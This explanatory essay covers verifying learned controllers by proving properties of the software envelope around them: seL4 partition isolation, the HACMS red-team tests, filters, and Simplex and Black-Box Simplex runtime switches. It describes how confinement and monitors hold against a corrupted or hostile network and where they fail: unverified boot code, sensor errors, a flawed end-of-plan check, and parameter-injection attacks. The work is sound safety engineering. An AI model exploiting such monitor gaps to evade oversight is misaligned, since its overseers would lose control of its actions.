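# Verifying the software around a learned component versus verifying what the component learned

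## Two ways to assure a system that contains a learned component

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with numerical constants, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers now put learned components into cars, aircraft and medical equipment, where a wrong output can kill someone, so they need evidence that the whole system is safe.

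They can look for that evidence in the network itself and in the conventional software around it, which limits what the network's outputs can do. This software, called the envelope, consists of the operating-system kernel that confines the network, the monitor that watches it, the switch that can take control away from it, and the simpler controller, or fallback, that then takes over. A proof about the envelope and a proof about the network support different conclusions, even when both concern the same vehicle.

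### What a formal proof consists of

A formal proof about a system shows mathematically that a description of the system has a stated property, and a computer program normally checks each step. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verification tool reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool typically also provides a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails.

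The property is the specification, a precise statement of what the system should do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two aircraft in formation at the same altitude that must stay at least 30 metres apart. If their positions are (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the specification is that √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0 at all times.

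This is a safety property, which means it requires that nothing bad ever happens. *Robustly Safe Compilation or, Efficient, Provably Secure Compilation* (2018) treats such a property as a small monitor that steps through the events of a run and rejects any bad sequence, so a violation always shows up after finitely many events. The property does not cover performance, such as whether the formation reaches its destination or how much fuel it burns on the way. A formation that circles forever at a distance of 31 metres satisfies the specification.

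The environment model describes what can happen outside the software, such as how an aircraft responds to its controls. Modellers often include more behaviour than can occur in reality, since a proof that covers extra cases still covers the real ones. Seshia and colleagues say that for rush-hour traffic, this makes the tool report many failures that could never occur. A model that is too narrow is worse. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee is invalid where the real system departs significantly from the model.

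The model's accuracy is thus part of the trusted base, which is everything that a guarantee depends on but its proof does not check. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by the seL4 developers, lists most of the trusted base for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs. According to that document, the proofs reach down to the C code and on some processors to the binary code, but they leave out the hardware, cache management, about 1,200 lines of boot code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly. They also assume that devices with direct access to memory are absent or do not misbehave. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, which does not include timing channels.

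Defects have turned up where one would expect from this list. By their own count, the seL4 developers have found no defects affecting functional correctness in the 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished that proof in 2009. They also report finding small defects over the same period in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code.

### Why a trained network resists software assurance

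According to Collins Aerospace's account of its work for the US defense research agency DARPA, civil aviation certification assumes that engineers completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before it operates. With ordinary code, they can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and then test until every part of the code has run.

Little in a neural network can be traced from specification to implementation. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) observes that the network's specification is in effect a set of training examples. Seshia and colleagues ask what a written specification would look like for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image. Nobody knows how to state in logic which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. The implementation consists of weights, which no human can interpret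 one by one.

Structural coverage, the standard measure of test thoroughness, also fails for neural networks. It measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and in conventional software a low figure means that some branches are untested. In a neural network, every neuron plays some part in every computation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore score 100 percent, which makes the score uninformative.

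The remaining method is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting the errors. A tester who sees no failure in n independent trials can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs about once in a billion flight hours, so demonstrating that rate by sampling would take about three billion hours of failure-free operation under representative conditions. A correct answer on one input also does not guarantee correct answers on nearly identical inputs. The National Academies committee reproduces a well-known example in which a change invisible to the human eye caused a network to classify a school bus as an "ostrich".

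The committee also compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier it cites with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect of a whole system. The comparison is rough because one figure measures errors per image and the other failures per hour, but the difference in units cannot explain such a large gap. The committee concludes that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though their learned components cannot.

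Regulators have moved slowly for these reasons. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a joint European and American standard for machine learning in aircraft. Its planned first release covers only the two lower assurance levels they discuss, C and D. The working group had not agreed on levels A and B, which apply to more critical functions. The European regulator published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments as of September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

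### The two claims

The symbol p stands for a learned component, M for the model of the environment, S for the specification, and E[p] for the envelope with p plugged into it. The sign ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies".

An **envelope claim** has the form

for every p: M ∥ E[p] ⊨ S.

Whatever component sits inside the envelope, the system meets its specification in the modelled environment.

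A **behaviour claim** concerns one particular trained component, p₀:

M ∥ p₀ ⊨ S,

or, more weakly,

for every input x in a set X: p₀(x) lies in a set Y.

The weaker form describes the network as a function from inputs to outputs and doesn't mention the environment. It bears on safety only through a further argument that outputs in Y, on inputs in X, keep the system within S. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) states that even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it.

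Computer security has long used the same contrast. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) applies ordinary satisfaction to a whole program, whereas a partial program *robustly* satisfies a property if the property holds after the program is linked with any attacker's code. An envelope claim is robust satisfaction with the network in place of the attacker's code. Such proofs exist for real programming languages. *SecRef* (2025) proves that a program verified in the language F* keeps its guarantee when linked with arbitrary unverified code, provided that execution starts in the verified program.

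Because the proof treats the network as an attacker, it needs no theory of how the network fails. Most networks fail because of something they did not learn, but the claim covers every p, whether it results from gaps in the training data, a corrupted weight file or deliberate sabotage.

"Every p", however, includes only components that can affect the world solely through the envelope. The claim does not cover a network whose process can overwrite the monitor's memory or send commands to the motors along a second wire. The kernel and the hardware have to prevent such access.

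### What the quantifier buys and what it costs

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network on new data, so that p₀ becomes p₁. The envelope claim already covers p₁. Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for software that filters the commands of an unverified controller. They count among its main attractions that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when the controller changes, and that verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. A behaviour claim about p₀ has to be proved again for p₁, because retraining changes the weights that the proof was about.

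An envelope claim, however, does not establish whether p does its job well. The claim must hold even if the component outputs random numbers, so S can contain only what the envelope can enforce without relying on the component. S can include "never hit the wall", for example, but it can include "arrive at the airport" only if the envelope can navigate there by itself, in which case the network is unnecessary.

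An envelope that ignores the network and keeps the car parked trivially satisfies "never hit the wall" for every p. Hobbs and colleagues exclude this with a second design objective. Their filter takes the system's state and the controller's command, and outputs a safe command as close to the controller's as possible. The safety proof does not establish how close it gets, which is a question of performance. They also caution that such a filter should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and should not replace it.

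For a system that contains the envelope, the envelope claim is logically stronger because it implies M ∥ E[p₀] ⊨ S for the installed network p₀. The converse does not hold, because a system may be safe with p₀ but unsafe with another component in its place. In that case, only a proof that uses properties of p₀ can establish that the system is safe.

The two kinds of analysis can also work together. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) considers an automatic emergency braking system that uses a learned classifier to process camera images. A system-level verifier first replaces the classifier with two extreme abstractions of it and checks the resulting system against the braking specification. A second tool then searches for changes to the images that could lead to a violation of that specification. This focuses the analysis on classifier mistakes that matter for braking. However, if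 the search finds no such changes, that does not prove the classifier is free of these mistakes.

### Three cases

The first example is a network confined to a memory partition. The seL4 proofs establish that, in the configurations they cover, an application on the kernel cannot modify data without authorisation or interfere with other applications' access to resources. The proofs don't depend on any property of the application, so this is an envelope claim, and it holds for a network as it does for any other program. Integrity fails, however, if the configuration gives isolated components write access to each other. The specification also covers only memory. If a network with permission to send steering commands sends one that turns the car into oncoming traffic, the kernel delivers it unchanged.

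Now suppose those steering commands are scaled so that −1 is full left and +1 is full right, and each command u is clamped by the function max(−1, min(1, u)). One line of arithmetic proves that every possible network then yields a command between −1 and 1. This is again an envelope claim, but a weak one, because full left is permitted and may be fatal. Hobbs and colleagues call a clamped control law *admissible*, meaning that the actuators can carry it out, and reserve *safe* for a law that keeps the system within its constraints for all future time. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour violates no constraint because it has not hit the wall yet, but it will hit it in about 14 milliseconds whatever the command. Proving that the car never hits the wall, for every network, requires an envelope that intervenes while braking can still stop the car in time. The envelope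 therefore needs a measurement of the car's state, a model of its brakes and an alternative to the network's command. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which switches between an unverified controller and a trusted fallback.

The remaining case is a network proved to output "turn" throughout a given region of its inputs, such as all those describing another aircraft close ahead. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites a proof of this general kind for a neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Researchers checked the network against exact safety properties using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. A proof of "turn" is a behaviour claim in the weaker form, with the region as X and "turn" as the only member of Y. Unlike the partition or the clamp, it establishes that the network itself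 gives the intended answer, and it does so for every input in the region rather than a sample.

The proof does not establish that turning avoids the collision, which depends on how both aircraft move. The network's inputs also come from sensors, which can be wrong. If the radar mistakenly places the other aircraft a mile off to the side, the input lies outside X, and the network may fly straight on without contradicting the proof. A retrained network needs a new proof. The method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) must also be repeated after retraining, because its results apply to one set of weights. It compares the network with a reference table at every point of a discretized input space and stores each deviation, so every input on the grid is tested.

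Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system's actions must pass a check, called a gatekeeper, against a mathematical model of the world. It extends the envelope idea to systems far more general than a steering controller. Are the gatekeepers' guarantees as strong as the envelope proofs achieved in defense programs, or does the unverified part move into the world model, the specification and the sensors?

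## Proofs about kernels and isolation in military aircraft

In DARPA's aircraft programs, the software around the learned component starts with the operating-system kernel. The kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode and has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can defeat every protection above it. A microkernel keeps the kernel small by running file systems, network software and device drivers as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the seL4 microkernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a complete proof is practical only for something this small.

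### What an isolation proof says

The central theorem about seL4 is functional correctness, which means that the code does what is specified and nothing else. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved it in *seL4* using three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. For scheduling, the abstract specification requires only that the kernel pick a program that is ready to run, or idle. The executable specification adds a rule for choosing the program, based on priorities and turns.

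The proof connects each description to the one above it by refinement. Let R be a relation that pairs states of the detailed kernel with states of the abstract one. The team had to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′, the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. The abstract specification then includes every behaviour of the C code, so people can read the specification instead of the code to learn what the kernel can do.

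This model also includes the programs running on the kernel. At each step, a program may change any part of the state it has access to, in any way. Klein and colleagues point out that their proof therefore covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". This is the "for every p" part of an envelope claim, and p can be a neural network.

A proof of functional correctness doesn't guarantee isolation, because a kernel could faithfully implement a specification that lets every program write everywhere. Klein and colleagues concede that any mistake in the specification carries over into the code, but argue that the specification is a third as long as the C code and easier to reason about. Proving isolation requires further theorems about what the specification permits. In 2009 the team had proved such theorems only for a high-level model of access control not yet connected to the code.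 Later proofs made that connection, and according to Heiser they now apply to the implementation.

Access in seL4 depends on capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that gives its holder specified rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. The designer's policy is the initial distribution of these tokens among the partitions, the separate compartments in which programs run. In simplified form, the two main security theorems are:

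- **Integrity.** If partition A takes the system from state s to state s′, then s′(x) = s(x) for every memory location x that the policy does not allow A to change.
- **Confidentiality.** Suppose two states look identical to partition B and differ only in A's private data. If the policy allows no flow of information from A to B, the states still look identical to B after A has run.

A third theorem, availability, shows that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. The design helps, for example, by giving the kernel no memory pool of its own to exhaust. When a program has the kernel create an object, the program must supply the memory from its own share.

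### What the proof cost and what it covers in 2026

The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into reusable tools and libraries. Before the C verification began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the code. The verification found another 144. Many were typing errors, but Klein and colleagues report that a number of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

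Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. When the team added a new kind of capability, they altered less than 5 percent of the code but needed about a person-year to prove it correct again, 17 percent of the original effort. Changing the envelope around a network likewise requires a new envelope proof, though retraining the network does not. According to Heiser, the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines by March 2026.

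Those lines establish different things depending on the processor and the kernel's settings. The table combines the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results that its *seL4 News* announced in 2026. Hypervisor mode lets the kernel host a complete guest operating system such as Linux, and the mixed-criticality extension gives each task a strict budget of processor time.

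| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes | yes (2026) |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (2026) | none listed | none listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | none listed | none listed |

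Saying that a system "runs on seL4" is therefore too vague to serve as a safety argument. On an ordinary x86 computer, the kernel has a proof of functional correctness but no listed proof that it isolates its partitions. Until the 2026 result for 64-bit Arm, no configuration with hypervisor mode had the full set of security proofs, even though most projects would use that mode to host Linux and run their existing software. All of the proofs assume a single processor core, though Heiser describes a multicore version as in progress.

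Every configuration in the table relies on unproved boot code and cache management, and none of the proofs covers the hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can access. seL4's developers also acknowledge a less obvious weakness in how they handle virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory. They proved that the kernel uses virtual memory correctly to protect programs from one another. But their argument that virtual memory does not interfere with the kernel's own memory accesses depends on a list of conditions they wrote by hand, and no tool checks that the list is complete.

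People kept finding faults in the unproved parts of seL4 during 2025 and 2026. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) reports a fix for a kernel crash that had affected every version since 4.0.0, but only in an unverified x86 configuration. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a possible crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, which has the most complete set of proofs, but those proofs assume that cache management is correct. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited unproved code in verified configurations, and they credit the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

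This is still a far better record than that of Linux, the usual alternative. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* reports that AI agents found 948 distinct flaws in Linux that could let a program gain privileges it should not have. Each would be a possible way out for a network confined only by Linux.

### The HACMS vehicles

According to DARPA's (2025) case study of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), computers inside vehicles long relied on obscurity and the lack of a network connection for security. HACMS tested whether formal methods could do better. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the two aircraft used. Researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the company's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter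 large enough for two pilots. The program assumed that the hardware was correct and that the attacker knew everything about the system, including its source code, but had no physical access to it.

The Red Team, a group of professional penetration testers, first spent six weeks testing the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the aircraft themselves.

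In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers rebuilt most of the quadcopter's software. They rewrote many parts, including the flight control and the code that communicates with the ground station, in Ivory, a new language whose compiler produces C code free of memory errors. The result had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. That label covers guarantees of very different strength. Freedom from memory errors is a much weaker guarantee than the functional correctness of seL4, since an autopilot without memory errors can still have a badly designed control law.

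The team also proved three properties of the whole system:

1. The software is memory-safe.
2. The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or comes from a sender without the right credentials.
3. The motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter.

After another six weeks with full access to the code, the Red Team could not break in.

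The second phase came closer to the problem of a learned component, because the researchers deliberately added software they did not trust. They used one computer on the quadcopter for flight control and ran seL4 with two partitions on a second, the mission computer. One partition held the verified security-critical code, including all communication with the ground station. The other held Linux and a vision application with access to the camera and WiFi drivers. Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way.

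This time DARPA gave the attackers root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition. They could run any program there, which is about as close as a test can get to "for every p". In six weeks they failed to get out of the partition or disrupt the operation of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the vision application, but every flight-critical function kept working. The verified software does not seem to have made the helicopter fly any worse, since the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

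In the third phase, the researchers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. On the helicopter, they proved the geofence functionally correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera module with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area. Several years later, at the 2021 DEF CON hacker conference, DARPA invited attendees to attack an seL4-based drone, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

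A failed attack cannot prove that attacks are impossible, and an intruder may have more than six weeks. But these tests provide evidence about the theorem's assumptions, such as those about the hardware, the boot code and how the engineers distributed the capabilities. A mistake in any of these could have let the Red Team escape, and they found none they could exploit. The tests did not cover timing channels or physical attacks.

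The result also depended on the aircraft being able to fly without the vision application, which made the application's destruction harmless. If an aircraft is steered by a neural network and an attacker or a software fault destroys the network, isolation keeps the remaining software intact, but something else has to steer.

### Filters around untrusted components

HACMS depended heavily on specialists. DARPA's next program, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, aimed to make the approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental" (Cofer, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE)*). Its goal was cyber resiliency, which Trustworthy Systems' *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE)* defines as the ability of a system under attack to recover and continue its mission, much as safety-critical systems already tolerate random faults.

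Security requirements often take the form "the system shall not". Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) argues that engineers cannot test such requirements and therefore need formal methods. The company planned to start with a simple drone, then move to mission-planning software for unmanned vehicles, and finally to the CH-47, a large transport helicopter.

Collins Aerospace's *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (2020) describes tools that work on a formal model of a system's architecture. An engineer marks a weakness in the model, and the tool changes the design to remove it, usually by inserting a new component between two existing ones. The tools generate these components from formal specifications, check the altered design and produce the code that connects the components on seL4. In one drone design, the engineers added seven security requirements. To meet them,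 the tools inserted a gate that passes messages only from ground stations that have shown they are trustworthy. Three filters behind the radio pass only well-formed messages, and another filter checks the flight planner's output.

The filter on the planner's output is the most relevant to learned components, because a neural network could replace the planner, which is complicated and unverified, without any change to the filter or its proof. The filter still depends on the kernel to protect its memory and to block every other route to the autopilot.

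### A neural controller in a partition

Suppose a drone's mission computer runs three partitions on seL4. The first contains a neural network that chooses the aircraft's next waypoints. The second contains a filter, and the third passes approved waypoints to the autopilot. The network has a capability to send messages to the filter and no other way to reach the rest of the system. Only the filter can send messages to the third partition.

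Suppose the network's program, perhaps corrupted by an attacker, tries to raise the maximum altitude stored in the filter's memory. The integrity theorem rules this out, since the policy gives the program no right to change that location. If the program tries to send a waypoint straight to the third partition, the kernel blocks it because the program has no capability for that channel. The program also cannot exhaust the kernel's memory by requesting thousands of new objects, because the memory for them comes from its own share.

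Neural networks make these guarantees harder to keep. They usually run on graphics processors or similar accelerators, which read and write memory directly, without going through the processor that enforces the kernel's protections. The seL4 proofs carry over to a system with such a device only if engineers also verify its driver. A hardware unit can confine the accelerator to its own memory, but no verified configuration covers that unit. Running the network on an ordinary core avoids the accelerator problem but makes the network slower. Networks also use a lot of processor time. The mixed-criticality extension can stop a network from delaying a control loop, but none of the isolation properties a designer would want from the extension has a listed proof yet.

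Suppose all these assumptions hold and the network sends a waypoint 200 metres inside a mountain. The message has the right format and comes from the right partition on the channel the policy allows, so the kernel delivers it. The kernel's specification requires this, and withholding the message because of the mountain would violate functional correctness. If the filter checks only the format, it passes the waypoint on and the aircraft flies into the mountain, even though all the proofs still hold.

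The third HACMS property was meant to guarantee that a legitimate operator keeps control, so it ensures that the motor controller will act on *every* authenticated, well-formed message, including disastrous ones. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a kind of attack that threatens the HACMS approach even though HACMS ensured that incoming commands were well-formed.

Taylor (2025) gives an example on a drone whose autopilot and WiFi drivers run on seL4. An ordinary list of settings specifies a take-off altitude of 20 and a minimum flight altitude of 10. The attacker adds two lines that set two pitch gains to their maximum. These gains govern how strongly the autopilot reacts when it controls the angle of the nose. Each line is a legitimate setting by itself, but the combination harms the aircraft's flight. Taylor's remedy is a tool called Datum, which checks messages against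 a written protocol while the system runs. For this attack the protocol requires

PITCH_GAIN_P + PITCH_GAIN_FF_P < T,

where T is a threshold. The rule is short and cheap to check, but it comes from knowledge of how this aircraft flies. Someone had to realise that the sum matters and choose a value for T. No theorem about the kernel could have supplied either.

Rejecting the waypoint in the mountain requires a similar but harder rule, because the filter needs a terrain map and the aircraft's position. The HACMS geofence only had to compare a position with a boundary, and even that check would give a wrong answer if the position were wrong. A geofence also does not prevent crashes inside the boundary.

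Without isolation, such rules would not be worth writing. A security monitor should resist tampering and see every action, and the kernel's theorems establish both properties for the filter by showing that the network cannot alter the filter's rules or bypass it. The filter still needs a correct rule for telling safe commands from disastrous ones, and the aircraft needs a safe fallback when the filter blocks a command.

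## Runtime switches between a neural controller and a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, uses a rule to reject a network's commands and a fallback to steer the vehicle when it does. Barron Associates, a contractor that developed the idea further for the US Air Force, traces it to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on it in the 1990s and 2000s.

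### How the switch works

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a physical system, such as a vehicle, with two controllers. The advanced controller normally has control. It can be a neural network, and its designers aim for performance, such as agility, low fuel consumption or a short mission. The fallback only has to keep the vehicle safe, so it can be much simpler. At each control step, the following happens:

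1. The monitor reads the system's state x, such as the vehicle's position and speed.
2. The advanced controller outputs a command u.
3. The monitor works out every state that u could lead to by the next step.
4. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from all of those states, the switch passes u to the actuators. Otherwise it passes the fallback's command.

Engineers certify the fallback, the monitor and the switch before the system operates. The advanced controller needs no certificate.

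The monitor has to look beyond the next state because a vehicle can be certain to crash before it violates any constraint, as when a car is two feet from a wall and moving too fast to stop.

### The recoverable set

Let f(x, u, w) be the state that follows x when the actuators apply command u and the environment adds a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. Let C be the set of states that satisfy the safety constraints at that moment, and let b(x) be the fallback's command in state x. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fallback would keep the system in C forever if it took over immediately:

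R = {x₀ : xₖ ∈ C for every k ≥ 0 and all disturbances, where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, b(xₖ), wₖ)}.

R lies inside C, since the definition includes k = 0. A run under the fallback that starts in R also never leaves R. If a run stays in C forever, the part after its first step does too, so f(x, b(x), w) is in R whenever x is.

The switch applies u if f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every possible w, and applies b(x) otherwise. If the system starts in R, it stays safe, by induction on the number of steps. If the state xₖ is in R, the next state is also in R, either because the monitor checked that u keeps it there or because the switch applied the fallback b(xₖ), which never leaves R. Every state is therefore in R, and hence in C. The argument uses no property of the network that produced u, so this is an envelope claim.

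Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at this speed the recoverable states are those at least 25 metres from the wall. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 28 metres, a command to hold the speed would leave the car 26 metres from the wall at the next check, so the switch lets the command through. At 26 metres, the same command would leave only 24 metres, so the switch applies the brakes and the car stops one metre from the wall.

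A real vehicle moves between control steps, so Phan and colleagues' rule requires every state reachable during the coming period to be safe and every state reachable at its end to be recoverable.

R depends on the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability kernel* for the largest set of states from which some permissible controller could keep the system safe indefinitely. A simple fallback usually recovers from fewer states than that, so the switch overrides the network in situations that a better fallback could have handled.

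### What the theorem assumes

The induction is only as good as its premises, and the car shows what happens when each of them fails.

The model f must describe the real dynamics. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor still brakes at 26 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

The monitor also depends on accurate sensor readings. If its distance sensor reads three metres too far, the car starts braking 23 metres from the wall and hits it at nearly 6 metres per second. Engineers can allow for a known range of error by requiring that the car be able to recover from every state the reading could represent, but if the error falls outside that range, the check no longer guarantees recovery.

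Timing matters in the same way. If the monitor finishes one step late, the car has 24 metres left and hits the wall at 4 metres per second.

The fallback has to work when the switch selects it. A proof about the fallback controller covers the commands it computes, but worn brakes can prevent a car from carrying them out. The system must also start in a state from which the fallback can recover, and the network must be unable to bypass the switch. The isolation proofs for seL4 help establish this last condition.

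### Verifying the fallback beforehand or its plan at each step

In the classic design, engineers must prove before operation that the fallback keeps the system safe throughout R. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues argue that this requirement has held the architecture back. For a system with linear dynamics and linear constraints, engineers can compute a suitable fallback and switching rule by solving a standard optimisation problem. For nonlinear systems, which include most aircraft, engineers have no direct method. They would also like to use the controllers that work best in practice as fallbacks, but these are often hard to verify.

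Mehmood and colleagues remove the requirement. In their Black-Box Simplex, the fallback outputs a sequence of commands that starts with the network's command u and continues with a recovery plan. The decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command repeated forever. Mehmood and colleagues call such a sequence permanently safe.

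If the module accepts a sequence, it stores the sequence and applies the first command, which is the network's command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards the sequence and applies the next command from the one it stored earlier.

The safety proof is again an induction, but here the invariant is that *the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state*. A new sequence replaces the old one only after passing the check. When the module applies the first command of a permanently safe sequence, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the resulting state. As long as the system starts with a permanently safe sequence stored, it stays safe whatever the network and the fallback output, so the fallback can be another unverified neural network.

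A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the network keeps control at every step if its commands always leave some way to recover, the fallback always finds a recovery when one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe sequence. Real controllers will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the result describes what good performance requires but does not guarantee it.

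The classic design and Black-Box Simplex both need a correct model and a correct decision module, but they find the recovery at different times. A classic proof covers every state in R in advance, and the fallback then reacts to events as it steers. Black-Box Simplex has to find a recovery only for the current situation, which is far easier, but it must do so repeatedly and quickly. Its stored commands also do not react to events. When Mehmood and colleagues added sensor error to their model, the range of possible positions grew with every step of the plan because nothing in the plan corrected for the error.

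### Robots and F-16s in simulation

Mehmood and colleagues tried the design in two simulations. In one, robots start at rest on a circle of radius 10 units and have to reach the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of one another. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at each step, and the researchers deliberately made them unreliable by cutting the optimisation short.

With seven robots, the fallback's plan at step 11 had two paths that crossed. The module rejected it and used the stored plan, which brought all the robots out safely. With 12 robots, the module rejected proposals 10 times, and every robot still reached its target. The smallest separation was 1.724 units. For seven robots with sensor errors or disturbances, the module could compute the range of possible future positions in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, within the 300-millisecond control step.

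The module's check, however, has a gap. It requires that the robots keep their distance throughout the plan, and that no two robots' straight-line paths intersect at the end of it. Two robots approaching each other on parallel lines one unit apart pass this test because their paths never meet, but they will later come within one unit of each other. The gap did no harm in the simulations, but the check, as described, can accept a plan that is not permanently safe, and the theorem holds only for a module that never accepts such a plan. Black-Box Simplex removes the proof about the fallback, so safety depends on this check being correct.

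The other simulation uses a textbook model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a large circle and fly towards the opposite side at 807 feet per second, so they would meet in the middle. The fallback is a neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Mehmood and colleagues had good reason not to trust it, because it was designed for pairs of aircraft and assumes that an aircraft starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

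The decision module required a separation of at least 1,500 feet, three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle (feet) | Closest approach, networks alone (feet) | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 70,000 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | 90,000 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them pass much closer to each other because it intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required. With 15 aircraft, the module's interventions produced something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The margin in that run was half a foot, far less than the error of any real position sensor.

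The F-16 results show that two unsafe controllers can form a safe system in simulation. The general theorem has a written proof, but the F-16 model and the rule for deciding that a plan ends safely are assumptions. The rule requires that every aircraft be banked by less than 15 degrees and that all distances have been growing for several seconds. The module relies on the aircraft then flying perfectly straight at constant speed, which would keep the distances growing.

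The simulator may also be too slow. It runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If 15 aircraft take 15 times as long, the two seconds between decisions are enough to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need a faster simulator, or the module would keep running out of time and falling back on stored plans, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having the network.

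### The US Air Force's program

The Air Force already uses this kind of switch with a human pilot instead of a neural network. Its F-16s carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control when a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The case is evidence that such a switch can work in service, but it is little evidence of how often the switch would have to act if a neural network were flying.

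The Air Force Research Laboratory also funded a three-year program, led by Barron Associates, on runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. These aircraft have several layers of control, so a single switch is not enough. One layer plans the mission, others manage the route and steer the aircraft along it, and the innermost layer moves the control surfaces. Any of these may contain an unverifiable component, so each gets its own monitor and one or more fallbacks. Each layer also has a contract stating what the layer guarantees under certain assumptions. A steering layer, for example, might guarantee that it follows the path accurately as long as the layer below keeps the aircraft stable. The contract for mission planning was still blank on a poster that the Air Force cleared for release in 2014.

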